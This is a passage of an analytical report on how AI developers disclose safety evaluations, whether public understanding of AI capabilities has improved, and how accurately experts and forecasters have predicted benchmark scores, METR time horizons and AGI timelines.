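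McCaslin and colleagues (2025) proposed STREAM, a more specific but voluntary standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. Companies that follow it explain how a test relates to a threat, how they built and graded it, how they elicited the model's best performance, and how people perform on the same tasks. These details would let a reader estimate how much a model's failure on a test means, which the phrase "cannot rule out" doesn't allow.

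### What companies must disclose

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe the role of any outside evaluators. They must send summaries of their risk assessments for models used internally to the state, but the public doesn't see these. Companies may redact trade secrets if they describe and justify the redactions as far as they can and keep the full text for five years. The act doesn't require them to hire outside auditors.

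The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and keep documentation for regulators. Companies can sign a code of practice to help show that they comply. Those that sign also commit to writing a detailed report on each model and, with some exceptions, to having outside evaluators test it. The report goes to the EU's AI Office, while the public gets a summary at most. These rules could make officials much better informed than the public.

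Other arrangements are voluntary. In September 2026, six technology companies signed an accord at the White House. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It has no legal force. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* links the accord to Anthropic's decision to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to its staff's. Anthropic plans three levels of access for different evaluators, some of whom will need permission to publish. OpenAI has also said it will let outsiders evaluate its models.

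CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes the terms for the first team, announced on 15 October. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can publish without prior approval, and Anthropic can redact only limited categories of information, such as customer data, privileged information and certain details of model architecture. In the separate acceleration study, Anthropic could remove anything that wasn't public. The new terms should let METR publish more of its evidence, but no law requires Anthropic to keep them or other companies to offer the same.

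## Has the public's understanding of AI capabilities improved?

Even when companies release their evidence, it improves public judgement only if people see it and draw the right conclusions. Most polls ask whether people have heard of AI and how they feel about it. To find out whether the public judges AI capabilities better than before, pollsters would have to ask what people believe AI can do and compare the answers with measured performance.

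### Awareness, attitudes and accuracy

Americans have heard more about AI. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of US adults who told the Pew Research Center they had heard or read "a lot" about AI rose from 26% in 2022 to 47% in 2025 and 48% in 2026. The 21-point rise from 2022 to 2025 is far too large to be chance. The one-point rise in 2026 could be due to sampling error, since Pew surveyed 5,119 people that year, or to Pew dropping a short preamble from the question.

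People who have heard a lot about AI can still be wrong about it, and they may not even have the same thing in mind. When asked what technology they first think of when they hear "AI", about three in ten respondents named chatbots and about one in ten named robots or science fiction.

Attitudes are an even weaker guide to understanding, since someone can know exactly what a model can do and still fear it. *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), a survey of 2,002 adults, found that 77% were enthusiastic about the potential benefits and 70% were concerned about the risks, so at least 47% were both. According to *Only 16 percent of Americans think AI will have a positive impact* (2026), most Americans are not especially optimistic about AI's long-term effects. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 US adults in October 2025 and found mixed views, much as they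 had in 2022. Stanford HAI (2026) compiled surveys from over 30 countries, but its chapter on public opinion mainly covers hopes, worries and trust.

A YouGov poll of 1,110 US citizens in July 2026 asked whether AI was better or worse than humans at different kinds of task. For questions that need factual knowledge, 44% said better and 18% said worse. For complex reasoning, 33% said better and 28% said worse, and for creativity, 25% said better and 37% said worse. The answers can't be marked right or wrong because YouGov didn't specify which AI system, which people or which specific tasks to compare.

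Respondents also seem to have interpreted such questions loosely. When YouGov asked whether AI was better or worse at thinking than various people, "better" led by almost the same margin for the average person (4 points) as for the average college professor (1 point). Democrats were much more likely to say that AI was smarter when it was compared with Republicans than with Democrats, and Republicans did the reverse, so the poll partly measured people's opinion of the other party.

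### A quiz whose answers went out of date

In late 2021, the research institute Ai2 gave 1,547 US adults a quiz of 20 statements about AI to mark "true", "false" or "don't know". Ai2's *America needs AI literacy now* reports that only 16% passed. According to *U.S. Adults Fail AI 101*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, a pass took 12 correct answers. Someone who tossed a coin for every statement would pass 25% of the time, so the low pass rate may partly reflect people who answered "don't know" instead of guessing.

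A bigger problem is the answer key, which marked 79% of respondents wrong for believing that AI could write basic software by itself. That is now plainly true. It also marked 64% wrong for believing that AI could transcribe conversations as well as an adult, although by Karnofsky's account AI had passed human level at transcribing telephone calls on a standard test in 2017. Even Andrew Ng, the AI researcher who founded DeepLearning.AI, was unsure of some answers. He had worked on a system that matched radiologists at reading chest X-rays, but knew that systems that do well in a laboratory often do worse outside it.

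If Ai2 repeated the quiz with a corrected answer key and everyone gave the same answers as in 2021, the share who were right about programming would rise from at most 21% to 79%, even though nobody had learned anything.

Other quizzes test different knowledge. Pew Research Center's *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities* tests whether people can recognise six common uses of AI. In a 2023 Pew quiz on digital topics, including AI, the median respondent got five of nine questions right, according to IT-Online. *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) analyses a survey of 2,301 Americans about how AI works, but people can misunderstand that and still judge its abilities quite well. No published series seems to have tested the public repeatedly on what AI can do.

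### What a useful series would have to ask

Each survey question would have to specify a task, a model and the conditions, so that researchers could measure the right answer. For example, pollsters could describe a typical bug in open-source software and ask how many of 100 such bugs the best public model would fix well enough for the maintainers to accept, given one attempt at each. They would need similar questions about office work, images and everyday advice, and would have to include tasks that models do badly, because otherwise someone who thought AI could do everything would get a high score.

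To track whether the public's understanding has improved, researchers would have to test the models again for every round of polling, because the right answers change. Suppose the true success rate on a task rises from 30% to 60% in a year, while the public's average estimate rises from 40% to 50%. People have noticed the progress, but they have gone from overestimating AI by 10 points to underestimating it by 10, so they are no more accurate. The average can also hide large individual errors. If half the public says 10% and the other half says 90%, the average is still 50%, but everyone is off by at least 30 points.

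The polling itself would be easy. With 1,000 people in each round, researchers could detect a change of about 4 or 5 percentage points in the share who answer correctly. Epoch AI (2026) already polls US adults with the company Ipsos, which recruits its panel by sampling addresses at random. The October round had 2,015 respondents. Adding a few questions about AI capabilities, with answers taken from current test results, would let researchers use a poll like this to measure how accurate the public's understanding is.

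### Experiments on changing beliefs

Without such a series, experiments could at least show whether evidence changes people's minds, but the closest ones have mostly tested something else. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts rated their agreement with statements before and after a short reading about AI. None of the readings changed their beliefs significantly. But these experts already had views on the subject, and the statements covered more than AI capabilities, including how much of a priority AI should be.

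*Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a field experiment in which some participants learned to treat AI as a "thought partner". Their belief in this idea rose 0.34 standard deviations more than the control group's, enough to move a typical person to about the 63rd percentile. The difference wasn't statistically significant (p was about 0.15). The researchers also didn't measure beliefs until after the training had begun, so the groups already differed at the first measurement. They cite earlier research on workplace training, which found that brief sessions often change attitudes immediately but the change fades without reinforcement.

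People's beliefs about AI can also change without any evidence of how it performs. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) found that describing large language models as companions changed which mental capacities people thought they had. None of these studies gave members of the public measurements of AI progress and then tested, weeks later, whether they judged AI more accurately.

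### From one performance to another

People see evidence of AI performance on only a few tasks and have to guess about the rest. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how they guess in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how a model had answered another, and could then revise the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such examples across 79 kinds of task. They call the pattern of revisions the "human generalization function".

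For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one didn't change people's expectations about the other, because they saw no connection between them. People reacted more to wrong answers than to right ones. The researchers trained a small language model to predict these changes, and it predicted a 46% chance of a change after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. In one example, a correct answer to a simple question about colours had little effect on expectations about a hard chemistry question, but a wrong answer lowered them.

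Using a person's answer to one question to predict their answer to another is sensible, since someone who can't answer an easy question rarely knows the answer to a hard one. It works less well for AI. After seeing the model Llama-2 work out an economic quantity correctly, people expected it to do basic arithmetic, and it failed. It also kept track of players' positions in a football match but got an almost identical puzzle wrong.

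A more capable model can therefore be worse for a user who misjudges it. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user has 100 questions of each of the three kinds. She knows the first model can do only arithmetic, so she gives it just those 100 questions and gets 100 right answers. She assumes the second model can do all mathematics, so she gives it all 300 questions and gets 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones. If a wrong answer harms her more than a right one helps, she is better off with the weaker model.

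To see whether this happens with real models, the researchers scored how well people's expectations would match each model's answers. If $b$ is the chance a person gives the model of being right, the score for a question is $b$ when it is right and $\alpha(1-b)$ when it is wrong, where $\alpha$ is how much more wrong answers matter. They then scaled the totals to lie between 0 and 1. A user with these priorities should rely on the model only when

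$$b \ge \frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}$$

so $\alpha = 1$ describes someone who needs 50% confidence and $\alpha = 99$ someone who needs 99%.

| Confidence the user needs | Alpaca (small) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.528 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.397 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.386 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.382 | 0.379 |

Of the eight models, GPT-4 scored best when mistakes counted little and worst when they counted very heavily. But its last place rests on tiny differences in a sample of 500 question pairs, and the expectations came from the researchers' predictive model, not from people who had watched GPT-4. The low scores in the bottom row, where wrong answers count 99 times as much, are more informative. They depend almost entirely on how much people doubted the model on questions it got wrong. A score of 0.38 or 0.39 means people gave it roughly a 60% chance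 of answering those questions correctly, whichever model it was.

Later studies suggest why people misjudge AI capabilities. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people predicted other people's choices much better than an AI system's. The paper also describes a study by Dreyfuss and Raux, who found that people expect AI to find the same things difficult as humans do. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found that beliefs formed on one task carried over to others, as if users had a single overall opinion of the AI. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) cites earlier research that found people tend to decide a language model either can or can't do something, which is a poor description of a model that succeeds 60% of the time.

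All the models in the 2024 study are now old, and Vafa and colleagues expected people's guesses to change as they got to know AI better. They recommended repeating the survey over time, which would show whether the public is learning the limits of AI's abilities. Readers have to generalise from published test scores too, as they do from any other performance. They may trust a model with their accounts after reading that it solved a famous mathematical problem, or dismiss it for work it does well after reading about a silly mistake.

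### How METR's chart spread

METR's time-horizon chart is probably the best example of an evaluation that reached a wide audience. An April 2026 *New York Times* article, reprinted by *The Indian Express*, called it an obsession among AI researchers, Wall Street investors and industry watchers. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, told the newspaper that METR's evaluations had "escaped containment" and reached far beyond Silicon Valley. Witkin quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called the chart "many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal".

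As the study spread, so did misreadings of it. In May 2025, Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* complained that people took the study as confirmation that AI would be able to replace most workers within five years. It argued that the study offered little evidence on this question, except against the most aggressive forecasts. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, accepted that the paper didn't apply its findings to all tasks, but found that posts on social media did. Thompson (2026), in *The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood*, began his list of myths with the idea that the chart measures AI's ability to take over all human jobs.

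Readers also trusted individual points too much. In February 2026, METR announced that Anthropic's new model, Claude Opus 4.6, could complete tasks that take people more than 14 hours. METR (2026) then fixed a modelling mistake, which cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the April figure as 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR wrote on Twitter, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee thinks the Opus 4.6 result did a lot to create the impression that progress was accelerating, although nobody could tell whether it really was.

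METR's staff have tried to correct such misreadings. In January, METR (2026) published Thomas Kwa's list of them, which included the belief that a horizon is how long a model can work alone. He wrote that it made little sense to care whether a model was 10% or 20% above the previous best. To show how much horizons depend on the kind of work, he estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. In February, *MIT Technology Review* called METR's chart of horizons "the most misunderstood graph in AI". AInauten News's summary of that article wrongly described the chart as a bar chart of hacking tasks.

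Careful journalists made mistakes too. The *New York Times* article explained that the chart didn't measure how many jobs AI could replace, but it described the horizon as the length of task agents could complete "reliably", when the standard chart uses a 50% success rate. It also reported that METR now estimated a speed-up of about 20% for software developers, although METR had called its data very weak evidence about the size of the effect.

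In November, METR published an update by Kinniment and colleagues with much longer tasks, including some that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises *MIT Technology Review*'s report on the update. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, but the newest models' designs had risen from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year. A reader could take either finding as the main result. The summary also gives the doubling time for horizons in the original chart as four months, when it was seven.

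### Is a misread result better than none?

There is a good case that the public's understanding has improved. Before METR's study, most tests saturated within a few years, so people outside the field couldn't easily see a long trend. Kwa considers the long-run slope more important than any model's exact horizon, and even someone who misunderstands the vertical axis of METR's chart can see that the line has risen quickly for years. The chart's fame also attracts critics, who explain its flaws to anyone who follows the debate.

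However, people may interpret the chart to fit what they already believed. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), another reprint of the *New York Times* article, describes how optimists took the chart as proof that human-level AI was close, while people worried about safety took it as evidence of approaching catastrophe. Sceptics seized on METR's first trial with developers, which seemed to conflict with it. If each side accepts only the result it likes, publishing both results won't bring them closer together. Corrections also reach fewer people than the chart, which anyone can repost as a screenshot. Thompson, for example, put most of his list of myths behind a paywall.

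Whether the public's understanding has improved depends on what people want to know. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed 35% of the company's four-to-eight-hour research tasks without help. Someone who had seen a horizon of 16 hours and taken it as a guarantee that agents could finish shorter tasks might have expected nearly 100%, which is about 65 points too high. Someone who had never seen the chart and guessed 5% would have been off by only 30 points. But the first person would know that agents could do longer tasks than in March, and the second might not.

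The chart has therefore probably helped people decide whether to take AI progress seriously, but it may have harmed those deciding what work to hand over to AI. This is an inference from how people misread the chart, because nobody seems to have tested readers' beliefs before and after they saw it.

### Learning about AI by using it

Many people can now draw on their own experience of AI. Ipsos' *Half of Americans report using AI services* (2026) found in April that 50% of Americans had used an AI service in the past week. In Pew's February survey, 51% said they didn't use chatbots at all, so about half the public has to rely mainly on what others report about chatbots.

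Direct use has advantages over a benchmark because the user tries tasks she cares about and can see at once whether an email sounds right. But she learns little about tasks she never tries. Because people react strongly to errors and carry beliefs from one task to another, someone who gave up after a bad answer two years ago may not discover that newer models answer the same question correctly.

Reliability is also hard to judge from a few tries. If a model fails at a task 30% of the time, about one in six users who try it five times will see it succeed every time. These users will think it dependable, and the less they check its work, the longer they may take to find out that it isn't.

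In YouGov's July poll, frequent AI users were more likely than people who rarely or never used AI to rate it above humans at factual knowledge, reasoning and creativity. They may have formed this view through experience, or they may use AI more because they already thought highly of it. Frequent use also doesn't guarantee much technical knowledge. In an April YouGov survey, 41% of daily users knew that "LLM" stands for "large language model", compared with 34% of all respondents. This is only weak evidence about how people judge AI's abilities, since they can use a chatbot well without knowing the term.

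Better evidence comes from METR's first trial, in which experienced developers believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. METR gave little weight to polls of Anthropic's staff about how much faster AI made them, partly because, according to Infobae, respondents had put little effort into their answers. Neither group knew how long the same work would have taken without AI.

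## Have researchers become better at forecasting AI capabilities?

Since 2021, several groups have published numerical predictions of what AI would do by a given date. Many of those dates have passed, so we can check the predictions against what happened. There is no similar record for the public, because nobody has tested its beliefs about AI year after year.

### How to score a forecast

For a yes-or-no question, a common measure is the Brier score,

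$$(p-o)^2$$

where $p$ is the probability the forecaster gave and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked its followers whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings during the year. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median answers were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, which average 0.26. Someone who had answered 50% every time would have scored 0.25, so on these three questions the median forecast was no better than a coin toss.

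Forecasters usually predict a number, such as a benchmark score, by giving a median, which they think the result is equally likely to exceed or fall short of, and often a range. A good forecaster's 80% range should miss the result one time in five, so a single miss is very weak evidence of poor forecasting. A single result above the median is even weaker evidence, but an unbiased forecaster would get eight in a row above the median only once in 256 times.

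That figure is valid only if the eight results are independent, and in AI they rarely are. A new training method can raise scores on every benchmark in the same year, so eight errors can come from a single surprise. Forecasters look worst when they err in the same direction year after year, because they have seen their earlier errors and could have corrected for them.

### Benchmark forecasts from 2021 to 2025

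In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had professional forecasters predict benchmark scores a year ahead. On MATH, a set of competition problems, their median forecast was 12.7%, but the best model reached 50.3%. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, they predicted 57.1%, and the result was 67.5%. They slightly overestimated progress on recognising deliberately altered images.

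In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a longer-range tournament in which experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting geopolitical events, predicted the best AI scores by June 2025 on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a test of reading long texts. The experts gave the results that AI achieved probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%, respectively, and the superforecasters underestimated progress even more (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

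None of the experts' three figures is strong evidence of poor forecasting by itself. If the results were independent, the chance of all three would be 2.3%, but the tests covered much the same models, so it could be as high as 21%. Chance is still a poor explanation, because most of the errors in 2021 were in the same direction.

The AI Digest survey, with 421 forecasters, did much better on benchmarks.

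| Measure | Value at the time | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result | 80% ranges that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning problems (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
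| FrontierMath, mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |

Across the five benchmarks, 81% of the 80% ranges contained the result, almost exactly the share expected from well-calibrated forecasts. But the 684 ranges covered only five results, so they are much weaker evidence than predictions of 684 separate results would be.

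These forecasters also weren't typical. Most had worked in AI for five years or less, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. They were therefore less likely than most to be surprised by a year of fast progress. Their record shows that some people could forecast benchmarks well a year ahead, but not that researchers in general had learned to.

Flaws in SWE-bench Verified may partly explain why forecasters overestimated scores on it. Epoch AI doubted that flawed questions had held scores down, because other analyses had put the error rate at 5–10%. But OpenAI's later audit implied a ceiling of about 84% for a model that only followed the instructions. Someone who forecast 88% could therefore have judged the models' abilities correctly and still overestimated the score.

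### Experts, superforecasters and the public

Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has regularly surveyed AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025 it asked for the best score in 2026 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives the median expert's forecast as 14%, rising to 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%, about the level forecast for 2030.

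A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Four earlier models had solved one each, three different problems in total, so GPT-5.2 added two to the number solved by at least one model. The 95% Wilson interval for five out of 15 runs from 15% to 58%. Even the bottom of that interval is above the experts' median forecast, but the interval is too wide to show precisely how far off they were.

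In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, superforecasters and the public to predict the longest 80% time horizon that METR would have measured by the end of the year. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. This exceeded the public's median and was within 24 minutes of the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

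The panel's longer forecasts suggest that the error came from expecting progress to slow down. The median expert expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the public by 2037. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes 1.2 doublings, or about nine months at METR's long-run rate of one doubling every seven months. At that rate, a horizon of 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 would reach eight hours in autumn 2027. The medians come from separate questions and needn't describe any one person's view, but together they imply that the experts expected a sharp slowdown, which hasn't happened so far.

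Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and ranked the groups similarly. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd's own forecasts from March 2025 also underestimated progress. Superforecasters' skill at geopolitics apparently didn't carry over to AI, perhaps because the assumption that things will stay roughly as they are, which works well for wars and elections, works badly for something that doubles every few months.

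People have mostly underestimated AI's test scores, but in two experiments they overestimated how much it would help someone in practice. Experts and skilled forecasters expected 27% of the novices with AI in the 2025 laboratory trial to complete the core biology tasks, and 5.2% did. The software developers in METR's experiment also overestimated how much time AI would save them. Revenue is an important exception among AI's practical effects, since even the optimists who answered the AI Digest's survey guessed about half the true figure.

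### A forecast that looked too low within weeks

Ajeya Cotra came third out of 421 in that survey, so her forecasts for 2026 are a good test of whether skill in one year carries over to the next. On 14 January 2026, when METR's longest 50% time horizon was about five hours, she predicted what it would be at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

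By early March, METR had estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. At the pace implied by Cotra's median forecast, a 12-hour horizon would have arrived in late July. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that it was no longer very plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks by December. Her new guess was a horizon of over 100 hours.

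The measurement alone didn't justify so large a change, because the bottom of its confidence interval, 5.3 hours, would mean almost no progress since January. Cotra, who had by then joined METR, also relied on other evidence. Opus 4.6 had solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 software tasks in METR's suite that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours. Elsewhere, agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, which would have taken a person weeks or months, though the instructions for such work were unusually precise.

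We may never find out how wrong her January forecast was, because all but the lowest part of her range lies above 16 hours, where METR's measurements become unreliable. She also wondered whether time horizons still make sense for work that takes weeks, since people can divide most long projects into shorter pieces.

### The grading of "AI 2027"

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes far more capable than people during 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its authors, had published predictions in 2021 that held up unusually well. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* lists some exceptions, including American restrictions on chip exports and AI's success at the board game Diplomacy, which both came earlier than he had predicted, and a rise in AI propaganda, which didn't happen.

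The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on measurable quantities was about 65% as fast as the AI 2027 scenario predicted. The SWE-bench Verified score was 74.5% in mid-2025, well below the predicted 85%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The 80% time horizon grew at 104% of the pace predicted by the authors' model, but at 66% of the pace shown in the graph they originally published, which contained an error.

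The overall figure also depends on the averaging method. The authors first averaged within categories such as revenue and computing power, then across them. A simple average of all 15 predictions gives 75%, but seven of them concern computing power. The authors' choice is defensible, and they published the individual grades, so readers can recalculate the average. By either method, progress in 2025 was slower than the scenario predicted. Its authors had described the scenario as faster than their median forecasts, so their best guesses were not necessarily as far off.

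The scenario also overestimated how much AI speeds up software research at AI companies. In an exchange at Second Thoughts, one of the project's forecasters said the grade was low mostly because the team had lowered its estimate of the speed-up for early 2025, not because it had changed its mind about how quickly the speed-up was growing. A grade can change a great deal when forecasters revise the starting point, even without any new progress.

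### After METR's November report

The AI Futures Project's new forecasting model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had, largely because the team now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) partly reversed this change, moving Kokotajlo's median forecast for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their timelines slightly again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and said they were somewhat more confident in them.

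Less than three months later, METR's study of Anthropic suggested that AI was already speeding up progress there considerably. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from the study that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast as before, a speed-up that came five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance. All of them now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

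Events that a good forecaster gives a 4% chance happen about once in 25 times, so one such surprise doesn't prove the model wrong. It is strong evidence against the model only if an alternative gave the event a much higher probability. If a rival model had given it 40%, the result would shift the odds tenfold in the rival's favour. The team looked for errors in its model but reached no firm conclusion.

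The size of the surprise is also uncertain. Lifland and colleagues' figure of 1.7 is close to what we get by attributing 80% of METR's measured acceleration to AI. Toby Ord argues that progress is only 1.4 times as fast. If he is right and AI still accounts for 80% of the acceleration, AI has made progress about 1.3 times as fast. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, so in that case Greenblatt's forecast was roughly right.

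Greenblatt concluded that he had been seriously wrong. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had put the chance of "powerful AI" by early 2027 at around 6%. According to Luisa Rodriguez, Greenblatt now thinks METR's report makes superintelligence within one to two years much more likely, and Buck Shlegeris gives about a one in three chance that companies will build superintelligence within a year. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. He also says that anyone who was paying attention should have changed their mind months earlier.

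These reactions are less independent than their number suggests. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a small circle of people, many of whose premises are still hotly contested, and quotes a sceptic who thought the redacted report was "missing too much". Lifland and colleagues call the report their biggest source. If METR is wrong about Anthropic, many people will have made the same mistake.

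### Extending a trend or relying on judgement

The simplest way to forecast is to extend the past trend, and forecasters who ignored trends have often done badly. On Cybench, the median forecast was 20 points too low. Among the forecasters who explained their answers, some relied on their impression that the benchmark looked hard instead of extending earlier results, and others thought companies would be reluctant to report high scores on a hacking test. On RE-Bench, forecasters who paid more attention to past rates of improvement tended to predict scores between 0.9 and 1.2, and the actual score was 1.13.

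Expert knowledge of a test can mislead too. An Epoch AI researcher expected the FrontierMath score to pass 50% easily in 2025, and thought even 75% was a reasonable forecast, because about three-quarters of the problems were at undergraduate or graduate level. The actual score was 40.7%. He later thought he had relied too much on these levels, which don't neatly separate the problems AI can solve from those it can't. He also thought he had reacted too strongly to one impressive model, o3.

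But somebody still has to choose which trend to extend. Starting from the five-hour horizon of January 2026, the choice of doubling time makes a large difference by January 2027:

| Doubling time | Horizon after one year |
|---|---|
| 7 months | 16 hours |
| 4 months | 40 hours |
| 3 months | 80 hours |

Cotra's range of 15 to 40 hours almost exactly matches the first two rows. She had noticed that recent progress might be faster than the long-run trend, but raised her median only from a little under 20 hours to 24. Many revenue forecasters also underestimated growth. They expected revenue to grow two- to threefold a year, but it grew 4.8-fold. Even from the true starting figure of $6.4 billion, their growth rates would have given at most $19.2 billion.

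Forecasters can choose between trends by fitting several curves to part of the data and seeing which best predicts the rest. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did this for four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, driven by models trained to reason at length before answering. This method tests how well a curve would have predicted the past few years, but not whether the cause of the acceleration will last.

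In November, Lifland and colleagues extrapolated several trends, including staff estimates of how much AI helps them and the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated. Most of their results put the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher between early 2027 and mid-2028. The results agree partly because most of the trends rely on data from about the past year at Anthropic. If that year was exceptional, most of the extrapolated dates will be too early.

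### Have forecasts of AGI converged?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can. Every group that has repeatedly forecast AGI's arrival over a long enough period has moved its forecasts earlier, though by very different amounts.

AI Impacts, a research group, surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences. In 2022, their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2060. A year later, the date was 2047. On Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, the median date for the first general AI system was about 2070 in 2020 and about 2031 by early 2025. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved his median for a superhuman AI researcher from around 2030 to 2027 after METR's report.

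The Forecasting Research Institute's experts remain much more cautious. In spring 2026, they gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, their median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median is 2047. Without assuming that it happens this century, the experts give only about a 40% chance by 2050.

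The same panel provides the best direct test of convergence, because the institute asked the same people one question twice, nine months apart. The question was how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where credit cards rate 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9.

| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

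The gap between experts and superforecasters fell from 0.36 points to 0.17, while the gap between experts and the public grew from 0.68 to 0.81. We can't score these answers until 2040, but it is mildly encouraging that the superforecasters moved towards the experts, who had underestimated progress less.

There is less sign that individual forecasts have become narrower. The middle half of the median expert's AGI forecast still covers 26 years. A forecaster at the AI Futures Project told a reader that another year of data should, on average, make the date of automated coding less uncertain, but that the uncertainty "could easily go up". If progress is slower than expected, the likely dates spread out over more years, partly because the project expects computing power and the number of researchers to grow more slowly later.

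### Why the same data leads to dates decades apart

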